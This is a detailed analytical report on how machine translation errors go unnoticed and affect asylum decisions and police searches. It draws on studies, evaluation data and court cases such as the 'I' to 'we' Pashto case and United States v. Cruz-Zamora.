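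The larger experiment involved 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. They had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish message and its English translation, said whether the translation seemed correct, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture. The first and last translations were accurate, and the middle two contained errors. Each visitor saw one of three kinds of error, chosen at random: clumsy English that did not affect the choice of picture, a wrong meaning that did not affect it either, or a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

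Visitors who knew Spanish very well noticed all three kinds of error. Those with some Spanish, by far the largest group, noticed clumsy English but missed wrong meanings, whether or not these affected the choice. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any errors, including clumsy English that native English speakers had spotted in preliminary checks. Perhaps they attributed the odd wording to the Spanish. This group had only 63 visitors, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to notice errors.

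Misleading translations cut the odds of choosing the right picture to an estimated one-ninth or so of the odds with correct translations (an effect of −2.18 in log-odds). For example, someone who would be right nine times in ten with a correct translation would be right about half the time with a misleading one. The visitors with excellent Spanish showed no such drop.

People's confidence did not drop along with their accuracy. The kind of error had no reliable effect on how sure they felt, so a supervisor would learn very little by asking whether they were confident they had understood. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know the language relied on translations mostly because they had no way to assess them, and less because they believed them.

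Visitors who had lost points to misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish. Those who had lost points were also slightly less willing to use the tool again, scoring 2.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 for people who had seen wrong meanings that did not affect their choice of picture. Clumsy English put visitors off about as much, at 2.81, although it had not affected their choice either. The difference between 2.90 and 3.00 is statistically reliable but tiny, and it arose in people who found out within seconds that they had been wrong, whereas a police officer or caseworker may never find out.

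Xiao and colleagues caution against generalising from a short, low-stakes session with a single kind of task. But errors were probably easier to notice in the study than they are at work. Museum visitors who volunteer for a language study are likely to be more attentive than most people, and the task asked them to judge every translation.

A conversation gives people more clues to a translation error than a single sentence does, since a strange reply can reveal a misunderstanding. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences tested this with simulated conversations between refugees and frontline workers in its project *Machine translation for crisis communication*, which ran from September 2022 to August 2023. Delorme Benites and colleagues published the results in 2025. According to the summary by Orrego-Carmona and colleagues, the participants reported smooth conversations without major difficulties,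 but professional interpreters who were watching noted omissions, interruptions, and wrong genders and pronouns.

The interpreters could compare each sentence with its original, while the participants could judge only by how smoothly the conversation flowed. In ordinary life, a smooth conversation is a fairly good sign that two people understand each other. It is less reliable when software translates both sides, because each person hears a sensible sentence whether or not it matches what the other said. The simulations predate today's best systems, which would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but participants would still be no better able to notice the ones that remained.

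### Do quality scores predict success?

Developers cannot have a bilingual person read every translation, so they rely heavily on software that scores the output. Mohammed and colleagues asked whether a high score means that people or programs can use the translation for a task. They used COMETQE, a program that scores a translation by comparing it with the original text, without a human translation for reference.

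Researchers had four language models translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. In the first task, native speakers read the translations and said how many people each text described. The answer should always have been one.

| Model | COMETQE score (Arabic / Russian / Romanian) | Correct counts, % (Arabic / Russian / Romanian) |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 81.0 / 83.7 / 85.6 | 76.9 / 80.6 / 77.8 |
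| Aya Expanse 8B | 80.1 / 83.4 / 85.0 | 75.0 / 80.6 / 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0 / 83.2 / 85.4 | 87.2 / 88.6 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 / 80.5 / 80.4 | 68.6 / 84.7 / 79.4 |

EuroLLM had the highest scores, but readers of its translations miscounted the people in a text about a fifth of the time. Gemma scored slightly lower and its readers miscounted much less often, so anyone choosing among the four models by score would have picked the wrong one. Most miscounts happened because the translation switched a person's gender partway through, in a pronoun or in the noun for their job, which made one person look like two. These are small models that anyone can download, and the best commercial systems would probably do better.

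The second task was a version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries negotiate by message and then move their armies. In this version, players score points for holding territory while keeping few armies, which rewards disarmament. AI agents played all seven countries. Four wrote in English and the other three wrote in German, French or Arabic, depending on the game. A translation model translated the messages between the two groups. There were 75 translated games, five for each combination of the three languages and five translation models.

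COMETQE scores predicted coordination poorly. Harmless clutter, such as a model adding "here is the translation" before the message, occurred 2,142 times and correlated strongly with lower scores (−0.93), but had no detectable relation to how the games went. Turning "disarmament" into "armament" had no detectable relation to the score (0.08), but games with more of these reversals had more conflicts (0.34) and more failed orders (0.32).

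The links with game results are modest, and they come from AI players, which may not react as people do. Players also coordinated better with German translation than in games played entirely in German, apparently because the translated English was more formal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much damage mistranslation does, but better evidence that a quality score can miss a complete reversal of meaning.

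Quality scores can fail to show even that a translation is in the wrong language. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a case in which one model was told to translate into Kazakh but produced fluent Russian, which got the best result of any candidate on all three quality measures.

### How accurate the best systems are

The best machine translation systems now compete with human translators. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that they surpass human reference translations on measures of accuracy. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs in the 2025 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall in that round.

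Human translators did better in the 2026 round. *In the Blind* reanalyses the published judgements, for which annotators marked each error as minor or major and scored every segment out of 100. Segments ranged from short pieces of text to whole spoken passages. People translating from scratch came first, with an average of 0.30 major errors per segment. People who corrected machine output averaged 0.36. Translations that the paper's own process had selected and combined from several AI models averaged 0.55 and came thirteenth of 44. The human translations covered only six of the paper's sixteen language pairs, and results from different years are based on different texts and translators, so there is no single answer to whether people or machines translate better. For an official, it matters more that even the top-ranked human translators made major errors.

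Cohere's *North Small Translate* reports, by language, how many segments had at least one major error when the company's annotators checked one strong system's output on the WMT test texts of 2024 and 2026.

| Language | 2024 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
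| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| Arabic (standard) | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Overall | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The same system translated both sets, so the overall rise mainly reflects harder texts. The differences between languages call for more caution. German and Spanish have vast amounts of training text, so the software is unlikely to be three times worse at them than at Italian. Stricter annotators may explain part of the gap, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not keep the same annotators throughout. The figures are most useful as a range, with a strong system making a major error in roughly one in nine to one in three segments of difficult text in well-resourced languages.

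Officials mostly don't use the strongest systems. In both large surveys described earlier, the tool most respondents had used was Google Translate. On the 2026 texts, it scored 68.2 out of 100 in Cohere's comparison, against 81.4 for DeepL and 84.4 for the best version of Cohere's own model. An AI judge gave these scores, and Cohere was comparing its product with competitors, so small gaps mean little. But Google Translate trails by a large gap. On older, easier texts, a different measure put it level with the leaders, which may be why people notice so little difference in everyday use.

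Speech is harder to translate than writing. It was the most difficult category in the 2025 round, probably because of speech recognition errors. In the 2026 data, the translations that *In the Blind* analyses scored 86.8 for software text, 82.6 for news and 63.2 for speech. On the spoken passages that people had also translated from scratch, the human versions scored 83.4 and the machine versions 69.2. Much of the shortfall came from weaker models. Speech scored 80.1 where the process had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but averaged 52.5 where it had kept one from a smaller downloadable model. A police force that buys a translation device may not know which kind of model it uses.

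Specialised tests in the 2025 round found that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences, specialist terms and gender. Public offices will meet all of these, because frightened people type badly and interviews are full of legal vocabulary. The annotators who made the 2026 judgements marked 561,481 errors without recording their types, so a major error could be a missing "not" or a badly garbled joke, and nobody can work out from the judgements how common each type now is.

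These evaluations are also a poor match for asylum and police work. All sixteen language pairs in the main 2025 list are from English, Czech or Japanese, and none is into English. The results can suggest how well an officer's English questions are translated into Ukrainian or Arabic, but not how well the answers are translated into English. The 50 languages that Cohere's model supports do not include Pashto, Somali, Tigrinya or Kurdish. One stage of its training made translation worse in some low-resource languages because the AI judge meant to reward good translations was itself weak in them, so developers can miss errors for much the same reason as users.

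Linguists at a volunteer-based organisation examined chatbots in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish for Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*. One pattern they flagged was that the models assumed government offices were safe to approach. A Farsi reply, for example, advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. This was dangerous advice rather than a mistranslation, but an official who asks a chatbot to draft a reply in Farsi, as well as translate one, could not see the danger.

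### The chance of an error in a whole interview

A low error rate can still mean a high chance of trouble in a long conversation. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of translated sentences contain a critical error, that the reader catches one in ten of these, and that an interview has 300 sentences. Each sentence then has a 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 chance of containing an error that nobody catches. If the sentences are independent of one another, the chance of at least one uncaught error is

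1 − (1 − 0.009)^300 ≈ 0.93

or about 93%. The average interview would contain 2.7 such errors. The chance falls as the software improves:

| Sentences with a critical error | Average uncaught errors per interview | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 93% |
| 0.5% | 1.35 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 0.027 | 3% |

In this example, the reader's checking barely lowers the risk. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one uncaught error is 95% if the reader catches nothing, and only about two percentage points lower if the reader catches a tenth of the errors. A checker who caught nine errors in ten would lower it to 26%, nearly the same gain as using software that makes a tenth as many errors.

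Both starting figures are assumptions. The evaluations count major errors per segment, on texts that the organisers often chose for their difficulty, and many of these errors would not affect a decision. Interviews may contain simpler sentences, but they are spoken, and often in languages the software handles less well. The true rate could be well above or below 1%, and it surely varies with language and tool.

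It is also doubtful that errors are independent, because they tend to come in groups. A system that gets a word wrong once will often get it wrong every time, and a bad microphone or an unfamiliar dialect affects the whole interview. If the 2.7 uncaught errors typically came in groups of five, the chance that an interview contains any would be about 42% instead of 93%. In a more extreme case, one interview in ten has a very bad connection and critical errors in 10% of its sentences, while the other nine have none. The average rate is still 1%, but only about a tenth of interviews contain an uncaught error.

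When errors are concentrated in fewer interviews, they harm fewer people but harm each of them more, since each of those interviews would contain about 27 uncaught errors. Whether anyone notices depends on the kind of error. A very bad connection might produce enough nonsense to make the officer stop. A repeated mistake can be harder to notice because the English account stays consistent, as when the software translates "cousin" as "brother" every time.

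## Translation errors in asylum claims

Asylum applicants usually have to give their account several times: on a form, to an officer, in a long interview and perhaps to a judge. Different people or programs may translate each version, so an error that nobody could see in one document can make it contradict another. Officials look for contradictions as possible signs of an invented story, so they may mistake a translation error for a lie.

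### How a mistranslation becomes a refusal

Few people fleeing persecution can bring documents that prove it, so a claim often depends on whether officials believe the applicant. British caseworkers must follow the Home Office guidance *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* in deciding this. Immigration Barrister, a law firm, lists the main indicators of credibility as specific detail, plausibility, internal consistency and consistency with outside evidence, and adds that recent case law calls for caution in applying them.

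Suppose a woman writes in Pashto that she escaped an attack alone. A translation program changes "I" to "we", and a helper files the English version, which the woman cannot read. Months later, an official asks about the attack, and a human interpreter correctly conveys her answer that she was alone. The official has two fluent English accounts that disagree about whether she was alone. Neither shows any sign of a translation error, so the official concludes that she has changed her story and refuses the claim.

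She may first learn of the contradiction from the refusal. To correct it, she needs the Pashto original, someone who can read both versions, and enough time before the appeal. If she spoke into an app instead of writing, there may be no original to check.

Judges sometimes hold applicants' failure to report translation errors earlier against them. In case UI-2025-003218, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from Britain's first-tier immigration judges, quoted a judge's reasons for disbelieving a man who had called the same person Abdullah in his questionnaires and Osman Mohammed in his interview. The man blamed a telephone interpreter. The judge called the difference "a fundamental inconsistency" and noted that he had never tried to correct the mistake. The judge also noted that he had submitted the questionnaires more than a year apart, which made a single slip by an interpreter a weaker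 explanation. That reasoning would be less reliable if software had done the translation, because software can make the same mistake every time.

Raising concerns about translated answers early doesn't always help. In case UI-2023-005215, an applicant blamed a translation app for differences between his registration questionnaire of January 2020 and his asylum interview of February 2021. He had raised his concern about the earlier answers at the third and fourth questions of that interview. The Home Office still relied on the inconsistencies when it decided his claim the following month, and his lawyers raised the app again on appeal. The first judge found him not credible because of inconsistency, but the Upper Tribunal noted that the judge had made no express finding about the app.

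Asylum applicants in the United States may not be able to follow arguments about their supposed contradictions. In *The Language of Record*, Everett (2023) explains that immigration court interpreters translate only what people say directly to the applicant and the applicant's replies. An applicant could therefore sit through a discussion of "we" and "I" without knowing it was happening.

Sometimes an error is noticed because someone who knows both languages happens to be present. In another British case, a certified translation of a statement by the appellant's father mentioned a "warning letter", although the appellant had said the threat came by telephone. The court interpreter, who knew Dari, told the judge without being asked that the father's original said only "threat". The Upper Tribunal recorded no criticism of the interpreter for this. The certified translation was probably human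 work, but the same thing could happen with a machine-translated statement, and an interpreter has no duty to compare the two versions.

A simple calculation shows how much an official can go wrong by not knowing about the software. Suppose that 40% of dishonest applicants contradict themselves on an important point, and that 10% of honest ones do so too, because people misremember. If the official starts out thinking that honesty and dishonesty are equally likely, a contradiction raises the probability of dishonesty to

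0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%

Now suppose that machine translation independently adds a contradiction to one form in five. The share of honest applicants with at least one contradiction rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%, and the share of dishonest ones to 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52%. The correct probability is now

0.52 / (0.52 + 0.28) = 65%

An official who doesn't know that software translated the form will still put the figure at 80%. These numbers are invented, but any tool that adds contradictions to honest and dishonest accounts alike would shift the correct figure in the same direction.

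Officials cannot simply believe everyone who blames a translation app, since a person who has lied can also blame one. To settle the matter, a competent linguist has to compare the English with the original, which requires someone to have kept the original and to know that software was used.

### Where machine translation enters the process

Machine translation is often in use before anyone makes a formal claim. *The Automation of Deportation?* (Browning, 2025), a law review article by a retired Texas appeals judge, reports that American immigration officers use Google Translate. In focus groups held for Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (Adensamer and Jung, 2025), charities reported that Austrian border guards and Frontex, the EU's border agency, use translation tools to talk to people on the move. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent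 with what the surveys found about officials in other services.

Austria's asylum authority also told the researchers that it uses DeepL to translate information about applicants' home countries. An error in this information could affect many people, because caseworkers compare claims with it to judge whether the described danger is real. An applicant would have little reason to suspect that a sentence about conditions in their province had been machine-translated.

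Applicants and their helpers also use machine translation for application forms, personal statements and letters from witnesses. Some do so on official advice. A British minister, for example, suggested online translation tools to people who had to complete a questionnaire in English. American officials have used such tools to read refugees' social media posts.

There is much less evidence of machine translation in the main asylum interview, where the law generally expects a human interpreter. Britain's Immigration Rules require the Home Office to provide one at public expense when necessary. EU law gives applicants a right to human translation in personal interviews, but Adensamer and Jung found that automated translation is unregulated in other parts of the procedure. *A Record Corrupted Before It Is Read* (Johari, 2026) points out that the EU's new asylum procedures regulation, which began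 to apply on 12 June 2026, contains no duty to disclose AI tools or verify their output.

In the United States, immigration courts provide interpreters for people whom the government is trying to remove, but people who apply directly to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) must bring their own. Wright, in a University of Chicago thesis, calls this a two-tiered system. Everett adds that an applicant who arrives without an interpreter may be blamed for the delay and eventually lose permission to work. Applicants therefore have a strong incentive to find somebody, qualified or not, but this does not show that they use a translation app.

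The closest documented case is the British one from January 2020. The man complained about answers from his initial contact interview, so an official may well have used an app instead of an interpreter when first meeting him. That interview was shorter than the main one, but officials later compared the two. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions people whom courts have processed using machine translation without a human interpreter, but it does not identify an asylum hearing where this happened.

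### The Afghan woman whose "I" became "we"

The best-known case comes from journalist Andrew Deck's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023). In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim an American court had denied. The refugee had said in her first interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail checked the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

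The error was discovered only after the refusal, and only because the woman had reached someone who could read both versions. The judge had seen the discrepancy but had no reason to suspect the software.

Mirkhail works with Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators. PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) includes a very similar story from an unnamed translator, who described the case as "recent" and the language as Dari. Respond Crisis Translation wrote in *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* that errors had led to the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee's claim "in the past year".

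The three accounts may describe two different women. If there was only one, people who had no reason to lie have disagreed about her language and when the incident happened, and differences like these can cause an asylum claim to fail. None of the accounts identifies the tool, the court or the person who ran the statement through the software, so an outsider cannot look up the judge's reasons and see how much depended on the pronoun.

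### Carlos in Calexico

Browning retells the case of a Brazilian man whom The Guardian called Carlos in a September 2023 report. Carlos had fled after gang members murdered his son in front of him. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held him for six months at a detention centre in Calexico, California. He spoke Portuguese and could not read or write. The staff spoke only English and Spanish, so they tried to help him with a translation tool, but it could not handle his regional dialect.

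One man's asylum application listed the wrong home city and state. The machine translation tool had translated Belo Horizonte, a city of more than two million people, as "beautiful horizon". In the section on what he had suffered, the form read "THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON" and then "IN THE POLICE I WAS SLAPPED".

Unlike the Afghan pronoun error, these errors made it clear to anyone who read the English that something had gone badly wrong. The staff were well-intentioned and presumably noticed, but they had no better way to communicate with Carlos. He could not check the form because he could not read it in any language. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, he sought the organisation's help after months in custody without language access.

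The case is good evidence that people in detention have had to describe a murder through an app. But Browning does not link these errors to a refusal, and the case does not show that a judge mistook a translation error for a lie.

The Guardian also reported on a woman fleeing domestic violence who described her abuser in Spanish as *mi jefe*. She was using the phrase colloquially for her father, but the software translated it literally as "my boss", and she was refused asylum. "My boss" is fluent English, and violence by an employer can lead to a very different legal claim from violence by a father. Spanish is among the languages with the most training text, so a shortage of it is not a good explanation for the error. Respond told journalists about this case too, but gave no public account of how or when anyone found the mistake.

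### Free translators for vetting refugees

In 2019, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on an internal USCIS manual for officers who read refugees' social media posts. Lawyers at the International Refugee Assistance Project had obtained the manual through a public records request. In it, the agency called free online services from Google, Yahoo, Bing and others "the most efficient approach" to translating foreign-language content, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate.

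The manual covered only refugees joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status. The United States admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of all refugees it admitted that year. USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether it used the procedure for anyone else, when it had introduced it or whether the procedure was still in use. A spokeswoman defended reviewing public social media as a "common sense measure". The agency had also said it would not refuse a refugee on the basis of social media alone.

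In its manual, USCIS acknowledged that online translation might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language, and left officers to decide when to ask for an expert. But an officer who doesn't know the language can hardly tell which posts contain slang. A draft internal review of an earlier vetting pilot had already concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and a separate review in 2016 had found that two cases needed a native Arabic speaker with regional expertise.

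In 2019, ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual tweets with their own. One Urdu writer had joked about being spanked a lot and also getting a lot of love from their parents. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." In Persian, a satirical question about whose child lived in America became "When will you taste America?" Current systems are much better, so these few examples are weak evidence of today's error rate.

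Mistranslation can cause errors in vetting even when there are no conflicting accounts. An officer can mistake a mistranslated joke for a threat, or miss a real threat, without ever speaking to the person who wrote it. Refugees can ask for a review of a refusal, but advocates told ProPublica that they typically get few details about why they were refused. The lawyers discovered the practice through the manual, and nobody identified a person whom the agency had refused because of a mistranslated post. Such a person would be very difficult to find when the agency explains so little.

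### Britain's English-only questionnaire

In 2023 the British government tried to clear a backlog of asylum claims by sending some applicants a written questionnaire instead of interviewing them. The policy applied to claims made before 28 June 2022 by people from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen, with Sudan added later. *Women's challenges and gender inequality implications* (Giustini, 2024) examines what the policy could mean for women.

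The form had 42 questions, some about legal concepts such as modern slavery. Applicants had twenty working days to return it in English, with a possible extension of ten. Robert Jenrick, then the immigration minister, suggested they get language help from charities, friends, family and "online translation tools". About 12,500 people had received a questionnaire when Giustini wrote. According to a newspaper report she cites, recipients returned 75% of the forms on time but completed only 10% properly.

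The policy created the conditions for the problem described above by asking people to produce an English account by whatever means they could find. The Home Office could then compare that account with their other evidence or call them to an interview. Jenrick said that officials would disregard minor translation errors but that core discrepancies would affect credibility. This distinction is sensible if officials can tell the two apart, but changing "I" to "we" is both a minor grammatical error and a core discrepancy in the story. The charity Refugee Action warned applicants that officials might think they were lying if an online tool altered their meaning.

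Giustini argues that women were worse off than men. They tend to have less access to phones and the internet, and may depend on a husband or male relative for both. Literacy rates in Afghanistan are 23% for women and 52% for men, and a translation app is of limited use to someone who cannot read its output. Women may also leave rape or domestic violence out of the form if the person helping them with it is a relative or a member of their community.

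This last point could also be an argument for machine translation, since a woman with her own phone could write about abuse without telling anyone she knows. Giustini is more worried that software would replace trained interpreters, who can help a frightened person speak and can be held accountable for mistakes. Under this policy, though, many women's only options were an app or a relative.

Giustini's article is conceptual. She interpreted seventy secondary sources, such as policy reports and news stories, and did not interview applicants or examine their completed forms. Her examples of machine translation leading to refusals are the American cases reported by Rest of World and The Guardian. She makes a good case that the policy was risky, but she does not document a woman in Britain who lost her claim because of a translation tool.

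### *AA v SOSHD*

A British asylum decision of 5 October 2026 contains an unusually clear record of machine translation in evidence. Lee (2026), a barrister who writes about AI in the courts, quotes the relevant passages in *AA v SOSHD* (SOSHD stands for Secretary of State for the Home Department).

A man known as AA appealed to the First-tier Tribunal against the refusal of his protection claim. One of his witnesses, YR, wrote in a supporting letter that he had known AA in Egypt, that they had taken part in political activities together, and that AA was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. AA's solicitors filed the letter, which had no statement of truth, the declaration a witness normally signs to confirm that the contents are true.

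At the start of YR's evidence, Judge CJ Williams asked how YR had drafted the letter. He replied that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to turn the text into a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral, finishing "let me know and I can adjust it". A chatbot had written this offer, and someone had copied it along with the letter.

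The judge asked whether YR had used ChatGPT or another AI tool. YR said he had written the letter himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and then asked his daughter to check that the two versions had the same meaning. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to notice this when the solicitors had not.

Nobody showed that ChatGPT had changed the meaning of anything. If the daughter knew both languages well and compared the whole translation with the original, it was not raw machine translation, and she may have checked it more carefully than many officials check theirs. But YR did not mention ChatGPT in his first answer, so without the stray sentence the tribunal would have believed that his daughter had translated the letter herself. He may have thought of ChatGPT as a tool that his daughter had helped him with.

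Because a human had been involved in the translation, Mr Lack, evidently the Home Office's representative, did not argue that it made the letter less reliable. He argued instead that YR's evidence went further than AA's own account of his political involvement. The translation could have contributed to this difference, for example if "distinguished" was stronger than the Arabic. Only a comparison with the original could settle that, and the passages Lee quotes do not mention the tribunal making one.

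Lee concludes that lawyers should check documents for stray AI text before filing them. This would have spared AA's solicitors some embarrassment, but it would not find mistranslations. It would also miss most machine translation, because Google Translate does not add text such as an offer of further help, and chatbot users can easily delete it.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that people use machine translation in the asylum system, including a government manual, a minister's written advice, a ministry's reply to researchers and a witness's answer to a judge. The evidence that it causes errors is also good, though less systematic. The evidence that those errors lead to refusals is the weakest, and depends mainly on the "I" and "we" case (or cases) and the *mi jefe* case.

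Both of those and Carlos's case come from Respond Crisis Translation. The organisation has a stake because it provides human translation and says that machines are taking translators' jobs. It also sees people whose cases have gone wrong more often than people whose translations worked. But its translators are among the few people who read both the original and the English, so they are well placed to find these errors. The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the court files.

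Repetition has made the evidence look larger than it is. Giustini, Browning and the Lowy Institute all retell the pronoun case, and details change. In Giustini's version, the error made the application seem to be for more than one person, whereas Rest of World reported only that the woman seemed to have had company during one event. The OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists five news articles, all reprints of one 2023 report by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

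A widely quoted figure of 40% has a similar history and cannot serve as an error rate. Ariel Koren, Respond's founder, told Context that one of the group's translators estimated that 40% of his Afghan asylum cases had encountered problems with machine translation. This is one person's estimate of his own caseload, and a "problem" could be anything from a clumsy phrase to a refusal. Rest of World had earlier quoted Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, as "expecting" that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be incorrect if people relied on machines. If Yaseen is the translator Koren meant, his prediction was repeated within five months as an estimate of past cases.

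The US Department of Justice, ICE and the White House did not respond to Context. In a June 2023 memo, David Neal, the director of the immigration courts, warned judges that services such as Google Translate were "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or sworn statements, and that judges should not advise people to use them for court filings. Owen (2025), then acting director, withdrew the whole memo on 6 February 2025 in *Cancellation of Director’s Memorandum 23-02*.

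Owen objected to the memo's "paternalistic and patronizing tone" and to its instruction that judges gather evidence outside court, but she did not defend machine translation. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR acting director rescinds guidance on language access in immigration court*, the courts were to rely instead on the Justice Department's general language access plan. Rescinding the memo still cancelled an explicit official warning.

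Recent British decisions are better evidence than the news reports in one respect, because judges wrote them and anyone can read the reasons. In *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, reported in Solicitors Journal, a 21-year-old supporter of the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party in Turkey, represented himself at a hearing in August 2026. The judge could not establish whether an interpreter or an online tool had translated his witness statement. She dismissed the appeal because the inconsistencies in his account, taken together, were material and unresolved. Translation may have had nothing to do with the inconsistencies, but the court could not have ruled it out without knowing who or what had translated the statement.

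Two British cases within six weeks of each other do not establish how common this is. In both, the question came up because a judge asked about a particular document, and other judges may not ask. There appear to be no official British or US figures on how many claims contain machine-translated text or how many refusals involved a disputed machine translation. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office measures errors in its AI summaries of asylum interviews and does not tell applicants about the summaries. But a refusal caused by an unnoticed mistranslation would appear in the statistics as an ordinary finding that the applicant was not credible.

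## Translation errors in policing and the courts

Criminal cases leave better evidence of translation errors than asylum claims do. Police often film their stops, defendants usually have lawyers, and judges who exclude evidence give their reasons publicly. In some American cases, outsiders can follow a conversation held through a translation app almost line by line and see where it went wrong.

### The "good morning" arrest

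In the best-known police case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 because of a Facebook post. The post showed him smiling beside a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette, at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His caption wished people good morning in Arabic, but Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that attackers had used bulldozers before, and that the officers took the photo and caption together as a sign that he planned to do the same. They realised their mistake only while questioning him and let him go, so the case never reached a judge.

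A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and soon released him. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. According to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police would neither confirm nor deny that report.

Nobody outside Facebook established what had gone wrong in the software. Readers who knew Arabic discussed it in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The caption was a single colloquial word, short for something like "may God give them a good morning". One reader pointed out that changing one letter gives "slaughter them". Another suggested that the software had confused the caption with a similar word that can mean "hurt", and a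 third found a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning".

In this case, the context made the mistranslation more believable because a bulldozer seemed to fit "attack them". A smile and a cup of coffee fitted "good morning" at least as well, but the officers had never seen that translation. A colleague who spoke the local Arabic could have corrected the error in seconds.

### Why a nearly correct question can defeat consent

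Most of the American cases are about drivers who seemed to agree to a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable unless an exception applies. One exception is consent, which allows police to search even when they have no evidence of a crime. Another allows them to search a car without consent if they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability that it contains contraband or evidence of a crime.

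The prosecution must prove that consent was voluntary. Judges look at all the circumstances, such as how the officer behaved, whether the driver seemed free to leave and how well the two understood each other. The prosecution need not show that the driver knew they could refuse, although such knowledge can count in its favour. If the prosecution fails and no other exception applies, the judge will usually exclude whatever the police found, and a drug case can seldom continue without the drugs.

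A nearly correct translation can still invalidate consent, because a person who says "yes" agrees only to the question they heard. If an officer asks to search a car and the driver hears a request to look at it, the driver has agreed only to a look. The driver may also understand what the officer wants to do but mistake the request for an order. If the driver then gives in, American courts do not accept that as consent.

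In ordinary conversation, people usually guess correctly what a slightly wrong sentence means. A waiter will still bring the bill to a tourist who asks for it in an odd way. But a court cannot assume that a driver guessed correctly, because the driver is giving up a constitutional right.

### The Kansas question

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on Interstate 70 because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen, sometimes aloud, and answered.

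Wolting and Cruz-Zamora managed the simple questions. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was going to visit an uncle in Kansas City and that the car belonged to his girlfriend. Wolting gave him a warning, said "Adios", and then asked if he could ask him a few more questions. Cruz-Zamora eventually mentioned that he had $7,700 in cash in the car. Wolting typed a request to search the car and pointed to his own eyes and then to the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go" and told him not to steal the money. The search turned up about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

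In June 2018, Judge Carlos Murguia of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas excluded the drugs from evidence in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*. Wolting had testified that he typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate translated the first into Spanish as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, and translated that back as "Can I find the car?" *Buscar* means to look for something, so the question made little sense when both men could see the car.

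The recording from the patrol car showed that Cruz-Zamora was confused, although a driver might have guessed what Wolting meant, especially from the pointing. Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter who reviewed the recording, counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Shortly before the apparent consent, he said something in Spanish about being "in front of the car because I'm going to look for it", probably reading from the screen. Wolting asked if he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered "Ah, okay" and then "Go. Yes."

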